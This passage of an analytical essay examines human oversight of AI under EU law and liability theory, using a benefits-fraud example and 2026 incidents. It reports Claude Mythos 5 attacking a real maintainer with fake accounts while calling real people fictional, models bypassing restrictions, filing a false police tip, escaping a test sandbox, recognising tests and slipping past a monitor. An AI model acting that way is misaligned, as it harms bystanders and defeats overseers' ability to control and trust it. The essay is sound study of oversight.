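- In an involved interaction, the driver says she wants to visit her sister. The planner asks when, and what she is bringing, and might end up suggesting the train. There is no fixed limit on the number of questions, and the corresponding term is a Turing reduction. With the same person as oracle, this set-up can solve more problems than an endpoint action can.

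A caseworker who can only confirm or dismiss a flag would be doing trivial monitoring, whether she has to sign off each decision or can only veto it. That label is misleading here, because dismissing a wrong flag is the correction the claimant needs. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the power to stop a process can be crucial for safety. In an involved interaction, the software might prompt her to enter whether a claimant's work is seasonal before it calculates anything, so she could prevent the wrong flag from appearing.

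They want the law to require at least endpoint actions and ideally involved interactions, but they think this makes responsibility harder to trace. The caseworker's answers change what the software does next, and the software's questions change how she sees the case. After twenty exchanges, it may be impossible to tell, even with a full log, whether the caseworker's or the software's contribution led to the wrong decision.

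This is a real difficulty, but "unavoidable" is too strong. The program in their model is deterministic, so with a full log an investigator could rerun the case, change one of the caseworker's answers and see whether the software still recommended stopping the payments. The rerun would not show how the caseworker might then have answered the later questions, and many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input. Even so, a log of twenty reasoned answers would probably show more about what she knew and considered than a single click on "confirm".

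The law can also divide responsibility without tracing the exact cause. Chiodo and colleagues cite a 2006 British case in which workers had developed a deadly cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell whose fibres had caused the disease, so the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Parliament restored full liability for each employer in such cases later that year. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts might divide liability for failures of human oversight in a similar way, and they oppose making the individual overseer solely liable except perhaps for malice or serious negligence.

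### Can someone accept responsibility without control?

Government ministers answer for decisions they never saw. In 1954 the British agriculture minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, resigned over his department's handling of farmland at Crichel Down and told Parliament that he accepted full responsibility for his officials' mistakes. Champagne and Tonkens (2015) similarly propose in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could agree in advance to take responsibility for what a military robot does, even without any other causal link to its actions. If they are right, an overseer who lacks control might still properly be answerable.

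But a minister has more control than this comparison suggests. She cannot check each benefits file, but she can influence the agency's budget, staffing and choice of software, and order changes after a failure. She also took the post knowing it carried this burden, and the usual penalty is losing her office, not a criminal record. An ordinary caseworker has none of that influence and may have become an overseer because her manager listed her as one. The comparison therefore supports making the head of the agency answerable, which might give them a reason to hire more caseworkers.

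Champagne and Tonkens rely on the person's consent to take the blame, and an agency could try to buy that consent. It might pay a caseworker an extra €20,000 a year to take the blame for every wrong flag. If she understood the risks and freely agreed, the arrangement might be fair to her. But she would have no more time to read the files, and the director could stop worrying about the 100 innocent claimants.

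## Can an overseer's corrections reach a system's goals?

An overseer's corrections change a system's goal only if someone who can retrain or redesign the system, normally the provider, acts on them. EU law offers a route by which a caseworker's decision to dismiss a flag can lead to a redesign. But the people involved must look for harm and breaches of the AI Act, and none of them has a clear duty to find out what goal the system learned.

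### Reversing an output and changing an objective

Suppose the benefits agency's software did learn to pick out claimants who repay without objecting, because the provider had labelled as fraud every past case in which the agency recovered its money. In effect, the provider trained the software to maximise the money recovered.

When a caseworker dismisses a wrong flag, she reverses that output and the claimant keeps her payments. But the system's objective stays the same, so next week's list contains another 100 innocent people.

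Suppose, using invented figures, that the system produces 100 wrong flags a week and the caseworkers catch 60 per cent of them. That leaves 40 wrong accusations standing each week, or 2,000 after 50 weeks. If the caseworkers' reports lead the provider to correct the objective after week 5, and wrong flags fall to 10 a week, only 4 stand each week. The 50-week total is then 380, made up of 200 from the first five weeks and 180 from the other 45. To match that total without the correction, the caseworkers would have to catch about 92 per cent of wrong flags all year, which is more than overseers usually manage in experiments. Each week of delay adds 36 wrong accusations, so a correction after week 30 would leave 1,280.

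A caseworker could reasonably attribute each wrong flag to seasonal wages or a clerical error. Better evidence of the software's objective is in files she never sees, those of claimants who cheated but weren't flagged because people like them usually contest the accusation. To find it, the agency would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claimants. It could also compare people with equally suspicious records and check whether the software more often flags those who tend to pay without a dispute.

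The provider might try to correct the objective by retraining the software on the caseworkers' decisions. The 60 dismissals would help, but the 40 wrong flags that the caseworkers confirmed would enter the data as proven frauds. The software would then learn to find people whom caseworkers fail to clear, as well as people who commit fraud. Similarly, Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, may lead AI agents to evade oversight.

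### From a dismissed flag to a redesign

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets out the steps from report to redesign in six articles. Like Article 14, these articles have no record of use with high-risk systems yet.

| Article | Who must do what | How the benefits case could stall |
|---|---|---|
| 26(5) | The deployer monitors the system and passes relevant information to the provider. If use may present a risk, it also tells the authority and suspends use | Caseworkers dismiss flags one by one and nobody adds them up |
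| 72 | The provider collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its life | The agency sends totals without the reasons for dismissals |
| 73 | The provider reports serious incidents to the authority, normally within 15 days at most, and investigates them | Nobody classes a wrongly stopped payment as a serious incident |
| 9 | The provider uses the monitoring data to reassess risks, and reduces them through design as far as technically feasible | The provider tests new versions against the same faulty labels |
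| 20 | The provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls a system that breaches the Act, and investigates the causes of a risk it learns about | The provider reduces the errors without looking for their cause |
| 79 | The authority evaluates a system that seems to present a risk, and can order correction, withdrawal or recall | The authority never hears about the case |

The chain is most likely to break at the first step, when the agency decides whether the wrong flags are a "risk" under Article 79. To count as one, they must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. If the provider's instructions give the software's accuracy as 90 per cent, the agency accepted 100 wrong flags in 1,000 when it bought the software. If it decides that they are a risk, it must stop using the software and lose the 900 correct flags a week as well.

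The agency would find the decision easier if somebody noticed that the 100 people had something in common. If most were disabled, for example, the case might involve discrimination. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so the agency would then have much clearer grounds for reporting the case to the authority. A goal that harms a seemingly random mix of people is harder to report.

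Even a provider that acts promptly may correct only the outputs. It could raise the score at which the software flags a claimant, shrinking the weekly list to 500 names, 20 of them wrong. That would spare 80 innocent people a week from accusation. But the software would still choose the people most likely to pay, and people would be less inclined to look for the reason once the figures had improved.

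The August 2030 deadline for systems that public authorities already use adds an obstacle, because it no longer applies if the provider significantly changes the design. Retraining the software for a different objective could well count as such a change. A provider that corrected the objective in 2028 might therefore have to meet the Act's requirements two years earlier than if it had left the objective alone.

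### Does any of these steps ask about goals?

The Act's definition of an AI system, which Nannini and colleagues quote, refers to "explicit or implicit objectives". Recital 12 adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context, but the drafters imposed no duty to check whether they do.

Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to describe what the system is designed to optimise for. The fraud software's provider would write "fraud" in good faith. To discover the real objective, an inspector would have to compare that description with the labels in the training data. Article 74 lets market surveillance authorities obtain this data.

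Article 20 offers the best chance for a correction to reach the system's goals, because it requires a provider that becomes aware of a risk to investigate the causes, together with the deployer that reported it. If the investigators asked why innocent people who pay without protest kept appearing on the list, they could trace the problem to the labels quite quickly. But they could also stop at the explanation that the software misreads irregular income, and correct only that.

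Article 14 does little to help overseers correct a system's goals. They must be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", in the words of the European Commission's consolidated text. Software that pursues the wrong goal steadily and accurately may show none of these. The stop button would halt the software, but it would have the same goal when restarted.

Nannini and colleagues dismiss systems that modify their own goals without outside intervention as science fiction. The fraud software got its wrong goal from training, before the agency bought it, so it didn't need that ability. Nannini and colleagues do conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour changes during use cannot currently satisfy the Act if those changes are untraceable. They expect technical standards to help, because the draft standard on risk management requires providers to consider a system's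 autonomy and adaptiveness. But as of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

### Setting limits before an agent acts

An overseer who can't catch a wrong goal by checking outputs might do better to shape what the system may do before it starts. Baum and colleagues proposed this for AI agents in September 2026 and called it "anticipatory oversight".

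In their example, the head of a research group puts an AI agent in charge of her correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines minor requests, dozens of times an hour. If she had to approve every action, she would be back to doing the work herself. Reviewing only overall patterns would be too coarse to protect what she cares about. For instance, monthly statistics on response times would not show that the agent had told a journalist about a student's unpublished result.

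Under the proposal, she first writes a "normative agenda", a structured set of rules, constraints and values that also specifies when the agent must hand a matter over to her. She might forbid it to mention unpublished work and require it to pass on every message from a journalist. The agent works within this agenda. Afterwards she reads its logs and the justifications it produced, and revises the agenda for the next round.

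The proposal draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise automation. A supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Of these, people are worst at monitoring over long periods, and they can watch less of the machine's work as it does more by itself. The supervisor therefore has to put more effort into planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

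A manager who delegates to a human secretary has an advantage over one who delegates to an AI agent. The secretary absorbs the organisation's unwritten habits, and the manager can ask whether she sees why something matters and correct her if she doesn't. A conversation with an AI agent may not change its underlying dispositions. Baum and colleagues therefore want the reasons behind the work written out in a form the agent can follow and a person can later inspect.

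They apply Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking test to agents by separating two kinds of human reason. Proximal reasons are close to a single action, such as a reason to brake now. Distal reasons include broader plans, such as a driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly and still drive in a way that defeats that plan. At the benefits agency, a caseworker who clears one claimant deals with a proximal reason. The agency bought the software for a distal reason, to find people who cheat, and she can clear claimants all year without anyone checking whether the software helps do that.

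People would still intervene during the work under anticipatory oversight, because the agenda also specifies when someone must step in. Anticipatory oversight would also partly settle who is responsible. Whoever sets the agenda would have to answer for what the agent does, even if she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. Baum and colleagues mean moral answerability, which involves owing people an explanation but not necessarily damages or punishment.

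An agenda's weakness is that it changes an agent's instructions and permissions, while the agent's goals come largely from training. Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure: the head of the research group might write a bad rule (specification), the system's designers might turn a good rule into the wrong constraint (translation), the agent might not follow it (compliance), or she might miss the problem in the logs (inspection). A misaligned goal mainly threatens compliance. A technical block on sending certain files works whatever the agent's goal, but a written value works only if the agent gives it enough weight, and a test in the summer of 2026 showed that this can be unreliable.

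### Claude Mythos 5 and the maintainer it treated as fictional

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It left them connected to the real internet and switched off some safety filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Nine of these runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which AISI had run 43 times, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

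In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The model referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI reported no real-world harm.

Cyber Daily reported that AISI had misconfigured the task so that it had no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive attempts. AISI said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions against this kind of behaviour.

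AISI then investigated whether the model had simply been mistaken about the maintainer. When the record of its work on a long task gets too long, a model continues from a summary. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers replayed the incident without internet access and added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They also questioned the model separately.

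After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. Yet it continued attacking in every sample, even with all 16. A section telling it outright not to attack worked much better, but in 3 of 25 samples the model attacked anyway. (Developers usually put such limits in the original instructions, where they might carry more weight.)

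An overseer who had interviewed the model about its limits would have heard the right answers but learned little about what it would do. The explicit ban is the most encouraging result for anticipatory oversight, because it prevented 22 attacks that the model had carried out when given only facts about the victim. But a 12 per cent failure rate is far too high when each failure is an attack on a stranger, so a written limit also needs a technical barrier.

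The model's reasons for calling the maintainer fictional were poor. In 90 per cent of its answers it cited a file in the project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many real developers keep such a file. In 12 per cent it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a synthetic world. All the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but their evidence is indirect because they had no detailed information about the training.

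If they are right, Mythos 5 pursued the goal AISI had given it but gave too little weight to the people affected. That still fits the definition of a misaligned goal, because neither AISI nor Anthropic wanted it to solve the challenge if that meant harming a bystander.

It also creates a problem for anyone who inspects an agent's work by reading the agent's own justifications, as the head of the research group would. In a separate incident, Anthropic's automated monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct, because the model's reasoning made it look legitimate. An inspector would need evidence that the agent didn't write, such as records of which outside systems it contacted, or the unusual data transfers that alerted AISI's security team.

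### What changed in later models, and who changed it

AISI ended the runs, secured its test environment and added monitoring, but only Anthropic could retrain Mythos 5 or train a successor differently.

The researchers built 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs. Among Anthropic's newer models, the rate was 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas the newer Anthropic models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

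The drop may mean that the correction reached the models' goals. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, which UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of a test in only 2 per cent of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave differently in actual use, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the drop to better alignment.

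AISI leaves open whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, although XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents AISI as disagreeing with Anthropic on this question. Better training seems likely to account for at least part of the fall from 60 per cent to almost nothing, but these experiments can't show how much.

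They also don't show that AISI's report caused the change, since Anthropic may already have had some of the newer models in training. The companies are publicly known to have responded to the wave of incidents that summer. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. This was a change to the training process in which a system's goals form, and the providers made it themselves.

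OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction in the same scenarios. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 7 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs the model correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Still, GPT-5.5 had mostly held back because of practical obstacles, so the rise may partly reflect a greater ability to overcome them. If so, an overseer who had seen only GPT-5.5's clean record would have mistaken its lack of skill for a good goal.

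AISI also had advantages that few deployers have. It could read the models' full reasoning, rerun the incident hundreds of times and compare findings with Anthropic's researchers. The benefits agency would have only a list of flags and the provider's support line.

### Can a provider show that it has fixed the goal?

Anthropic has more access to its models than any regulator or customer. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, the company claims it is "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment across their behaviour without its knowledge. It bases this claim on experience with earlier models, training processes that researchers deliberately made adversarial, the details of the models' actual training, and an assessment of the finished models. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

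METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

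Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. A deeper look at the models might have reassured them or worried them more. Their main reason for thinking the risk is low will weaken as models become more capable, whatever happens to the models' goals.

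A provider that had to prove a correction under Article 20, or an authority that had ordered one under Article 79, would face the same difficulty if the product were a general-purpose agent. They could count how often the agent misbehaved before and after retraining, but they could not yet show from that count that its goal had changed. As Cotra points out, there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and training may only have taught the model to do well on the tests.

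The fraud software is much easier to check, because it has one narrow task and nothing suggests that it could distinguish a test from real use. The provider could invent pairs of claimants with identical evidence of fraud, one resembling people who pay at once and the other resembling people who appeal. If the software kept giving the likely payers higher scores, it would still be optimising for money recovered. Testing a few hundred pairs would probably be enough to find out and take an afternoon, but the AI Act doesn't specifically require the provider to run such a test, and a caseworker who suspected the problem couldn't run it herself.

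## Does assigning liability give anyone a reason to fix a system's goals?

Liability gives a provider a reason to correct a system's goal if the provider has to pay for most of the harm the goal causes. It gives a caseworker almost none, because she can neither retrain the software nor afford the damages. The best defence of the allocation reading is that a rule about who pays can change how a company builds a system, and so prevent harm that no overseer would have caught.

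### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to make the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider", pay for it. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the compensation it saves.

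Suppose the benefits agency's software did learn to maximise the money recovered, and its wrong accusations cause an expected harm of 1,000 (in thousands of euros) a year. The provider can correct the objective for 200, reducing the harm to 100. The agency can't retrain the software, but it can add human review for 300, reducing the harm to 600. The caseworker has savings of 20 and can do neither. The table shows the result if the law makes only one of them liable.

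| Who is liable | What they do | Cost of doing it | Harm that remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Corrects the objective | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Agency | Adds review | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| Caseworker | Nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Once the provider has corrected the objective, extra review is no longer worth what it costs. If it still removed 40 per cent of the remaining harm, it would cost 300 and save 40.

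The agency could also pay the provider to correct the objective. The agency would then bear harm of 100 instead of a total cost of 900, so it would gain from any price below 800, and the provider would gain from any price above 200. But the agency has to know that the provider did the work. A provider could take 500, change very little and deliver the software with a new version number. An agency that can't inspect the training data might reasonably refuse the deal and hire caseworkers instead.

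Calabresi suggested that when lawmakers can't tell who the cheapest cost avoider is (the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost), they should put the cost on whoever can most easily bargain with the other parties to prevent the harm. The agency at least has a contract with the provider, while the claimants have none.

### When the caseworker takes the blame

A defendant is "judgment-proof" if it has too little money to pay what a court might order. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in 1986. Such a defendant tends to take too little care, because it can lose no more than it owns, however large the harm. Bauer summarises the effective limit on liability as the capital that a claimant can reach, whatever the court awards.

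For the caseworker, that limit is 20. Even if she could buy the extra review herself, she would spend 300 to save 20. The claimants would receive 20 and bear the other 980. The threat of dismissal may make her read files more carefully, but it doesn't enable her to relabel the training data.

Blaming the caseworker can also change what the provider does. Suppose she and the agency absorb so much of the blame that the provider pays for only 20 per cent of the harm. If the provider leaves the objective alone, it pays 200 in compensation. If it corrects the objective, it pays 200 for the work and 20 in compensation. Doing nothing saves the provider 20 but causes claimants 900 in avoidable harm. With these figures, the provider will correct the objective only if it bears more than about 22 per cent of the harm.

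The Florida jury in *Benavides* put Tesla's share of the fault at 33 per cent. If correcting the objective prevents 900 of harm, a provider with that share would save almost 300 in compensation. It would still spend 200 on the correction, but it would not spend 400. A moral crumple zone therefore weakens the incentive that assigning liability is supposed to create.

The same reasoning applies to reputation, which matters more than compensation in Elish's cases. If the public blames the caseworker, other agencies will keep buying the software. The EU's new product liability rules limit how much a manufacturer can gain by blaming an overseer, but this limit doesn't apply when a benefits claimant's losses are purely financial.

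### A goal that selects people who do not sue

So far the example has assumed that everyone who suffers harm claims compensation. If only one in ten does, a provider that is liable for all the harm expects to pay 100 if it leaves the objective alone and 210 if it corrects it, so it doesn't correct the objective.

The problem is worse with the fraud software, because its wrong goal is to find people who repay without objecting, and those people are also the least likely to sue. Its provider will therefore face fewer claims as the software gets better at finding them.

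Courts could multiply damages to make up for the missing claims. If one victim in ten sues, an award of ten times the loss would restore the full incentive. But Bauer notes, citing the law-and-economics literature, that a simple multiplier works only if the chance of a penalty doesn't depend on the circumstances. Here it does, since a tenfold award would be five times too small if the software improved until only one victim in fifty sued. Courts in Europe also rarely award more than the actual loss.

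The provider may also find a cheaper way to avoid claims than correcting the objective. It could raise the score needed for a flag, so that the weekly list has 500 names, 20 of them wrong. If that costs 50 and leaves harm of 200, the provider would pay 250 even if every victim sued. Correcting the objective would bring its total to 300, so it would choose the shorter list. The software would then miss 420 frauds a week that it used to catch, but the provider wouldn't have to compensate anyone for those. Liability would give it a reason to reduce wrong accusations, but no particular reason to make the software look for fraud.

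The provider's incentive to fix the faulty labels also depends on whether claimants have to prove carelessness. A court that knew about the labels would probably call it careless not to spend 200 to prevent 900 of harm. However, claimants may never find out about the labels, and a provider that investigates them creates evidence against itself. Under strict liability, the provider pays whether or not anyone proves carelessness, so it has more reason to look for causes that only it can find.

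### Moving liability outside the loop

In *Humans Outside the Loop*, the law professor Tschider (2024) proposes moving liability to the people who design, train, test and manage an AI system and select its data. She objects that, at present, "humans have become the safety in otherwise unsafe systems". At worst, she argues, a human in the loop protects the system's creator from liability and prevents any real examination of the technology.

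Tschider describes two ways this can happen under US law. First, manufacturers have long defended themselves by pointing to human error, and a person in the loop gives them more opportunities. Most states divide damages according to fault, but in a minority, an injured person who was even partly at fault may recover nothing. Second, companies use contracts to limit their liability or pass it on, and she says some now use them to make consumers supervise AI that they cannot understand. For example, if the terms of use for an AI-run insulin pump require the patient to check every dose and the pump gives her too much, the manufacturer can argue that she should have noticed.

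Tschider would replace this with a statute that combines regulation and liability. It would cover design, testing, governance and feedback from use, and let injured people sue. In the benefits example, that would move the cost from the agency or the caseworker to the provider, where it would do the most to get the system fixed.

The provider is not always the cheapest cost avoider, though. If the agency ignored the instructions and used the fraud scores to decide who gets emergency housing, it could easily prevent the resulting harm by stopping. If the provider had to pay for that harm too, the agency would have little reason to stop. Liability also has to fall on the company, not just on someone outside the loop, because a data scientist who chose the wrong labels may be as unable to pay damages as the caseworker.

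### Damages for near misses

A large enough disaster would make even the biggest AI company judgment-proof. If a model caused €10 trillion of damage, its developer would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone, and some disasters might leave nobody to sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes letting courts award punitive damages in smaller cases, in proportion to the larger harm that the developer risked but could not have paid for.

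For example, suppose training a model a certain way has a one in ten chance of causing a minor hacking incident and a one in 10,000 chance of causing a €100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is €10 million. Because the minor incident happens only one time in ten, a court would add €100 million to the compensation for it to make the developer take account of that expected harm. Weil would allow such awards even without malice or recklessness. He would also treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous activities, which carry strict liability under US law. Developers would have to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase.

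This proposal deals with goals more directly than ordinary compensation does. A minor incident may reveal a tendency that would be disastrous in a more capable model, and the developer would have to pay for the tendency as well as the incident. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Even METR's reviewers, who specialise in such questions, could make only a best guess about Anthropic's models. A misaligned model might also cause no minor incidents before a major one, leaving no early case in which to award the damages.

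In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Shavell and his fellow economist Mitchell Polinsky doubted that liability is worth its cost for widely sold products. They argued that regulation and the fear of losing customers already encourage safety, while lawsuits cost about as much as they deliver to victims. Adding legal costs of that size to the benefits example would raise the total under provider liability from 300 to 400, still far below 1,000. The fear of losing customers is also a weak incentive here, because the agency buys the software but the claimants suffer from its errors.

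In 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that private bodies under government supervision certify AI developers. In return, the developers would receive protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. That may be sensible where the customer can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. It doesn't help much when the harm comes from a misaligned goal, because the customer hasn't misused anything.

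Delay may be a bigger problem for lawsuits than expense. The jury in *Benavides* reached its verdict more than six years after the crash. An AI company might replace its models many times in that time, so the managers who decide how to train the next model may give little weight to a verdict that could be years away.

### Can a promise to pay prove that oversight works?

A provider can also accept liability voluntarily. In the benefits example, the agency refused to pay for a correction because it couldn't check the work. Suppose the provider charges 400 for the correction and promises to compensate every victim in full. If it corrects the objective, it spends 200 on the work and expects to pay 100 in compensation, so it profits by 100. If it only pretends to, it expects to pay 1,000 in compensation. The agency can trust the provider to do the work without seeing the training data, because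 the provider would lose money by cheating.

Bauer's 2026 model analyses promises of this kind for human oversight. A firm claims that competent people stand behind its AI and can rescue a job when the AI fails. The client can't see this ability in the finished work, so the firm backs its claim with a pledge to pay if a job fails. The pledge has to meet three conditions:

- It must be large enough to compensate the client on average, given how often the client can prove a failure. If a job is worth €10,000 and the client can prove half of all failures, the pledge must be at least €20,000.
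- The firm must have enough capital or insurance to pay it.
- A court must be willing to enforce it.

Failures become harder to prove if the AI that checks the work is built on the same model as the AI that produced it, because the two may make the same mistakes. If this reduced the share of failures that could be proved from 50 to 40 per cent, the pledge would have to rise to €25,000.

Courts may be reluctant to enforce a payment larger than the client's loss. Since a UK Supreme Court decision in 2015, English courts have refused to enforce such a clause only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer asks what would happen if courts counted preserving human oversight as such an interest. In his model, they do so only if they see pledges distinguishing competent firms from the rest, and pledges can do that only if people expect courts to enforce them. The law could therefore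 settle in either of two stable states. In one, courts enforce large pledges, and the pledges distinguish competent firms. In the other, courts enforce only compensation, so pledges don't distinguish competent firms and courts see no interest to protect.

For England, Bauer calculates that the dividing line is an expected payment of 1.77 times the actual loss. Above it the law moves towards enforcing large pledges, and below it towards compensation alone. A long enough withdrawal of insurance could push the market below the line, and it might stay there after insurers returned. Bauer mentions that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. (Firms could avoid much of the problem by drafting the payment as part of the main bargain instead of as a penalty.)

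A computer has checked the core of the mathematics, so those conclusions follow from the assumptions, but courts may not behave as the model assumes. Bauer calibrated the figures from legal sources and an earlier paper rather than estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has recognised this interest. Bauer's compliance firm could also gain if clients came to expect proof of oversight.

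The model is about whether people can rescue a failed job, so a firm with excellent reviewers could honestly make the pledge while its software kept the wrong goal. A pledge about the goal itself would be weakened by victims who don't complain. If only one in ten made a claim, a cheating provider would expect to pay 100 and keep 300 of its fee of 400, while an honest one would pay 210 and keep 190. Cheating would then be more profitable unless courts enforced payments several times larger than the loss.

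### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In several incidents in 2026, the developer was using its own model, with no deployer's overseer between the model and the people it affected. The developer had no caseworker to blame and was clearly the one who could retrain the model. These incidents are a useful test of whether a developer corrects a model's behaviour when it can't shift the responsibility.

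On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

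Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model was told not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the police tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

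Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude submitted the tip on 18 July and that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October. The police then found the tip marked as spam, and it had never reached an investigator. They called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic attributed most of the incidents to "persistence", its word for a model working around a restriction rather than stopping when it can't complete a task. It said it was changing its training to make this less likely. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The change to training might affect the model's goals, whereas cutting off internet access only limits what the model can do.

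Compensation is unlikely to have been the main reason for either step. A tip that went into a spam folder caused almost no loss, so a court would have had little to award. Anthropic may have acted to protect its reputation, to satisfy regulators or because it wants models that stop when they should. The case is therefore evidence that a developer with clear responsibility will sometimes correct a model without the threat of damages. It also illustrates the gap that Weil wants to fill, since inventing evidence in a murder case reveals a serious fault in a model even if nobody reads the tip.

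Incidents like these are also hard for anyone but the developer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 records of its models' work. That search missed a set of records, and in August Anthropic discovered a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records, used Claude to review 9.2 million of them, and found no others as serious. Victims can't sue if they don't know that a model broke in, so how well liability deters such incidents depends partly on how thoroughly the developer searches for them.

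Anthropic was only partly responsible in those four cases. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error connected the models to the internet although they had been told they were in a simulation. Correcting the configuration would have been the easiest way to prevent those break-ins. But only Anthropic could make the models less willing to attack a real system in the next badly configured test, which could be someone else's, as the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 was.

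### The planned EU investigations

The European Commission may soon test whether the prospect of fines leads developers to change a model before it goes on sale. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control. These duties fall on the developer and don't depend on a deployer's overseer.

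In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents, but the office judged them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

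A fine can be as high as 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in sales. None of it would go to the victims, but that doesn't change the company's incentive. A fine also doesn't require a victim to sue or a large loss to occur, so it could discourage dangerous near misses, much as Weil hopes punitive damages would.

### The dispute over the research exemption

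The companies' best defence may be Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development on AI before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The drafters included this exclusion to support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

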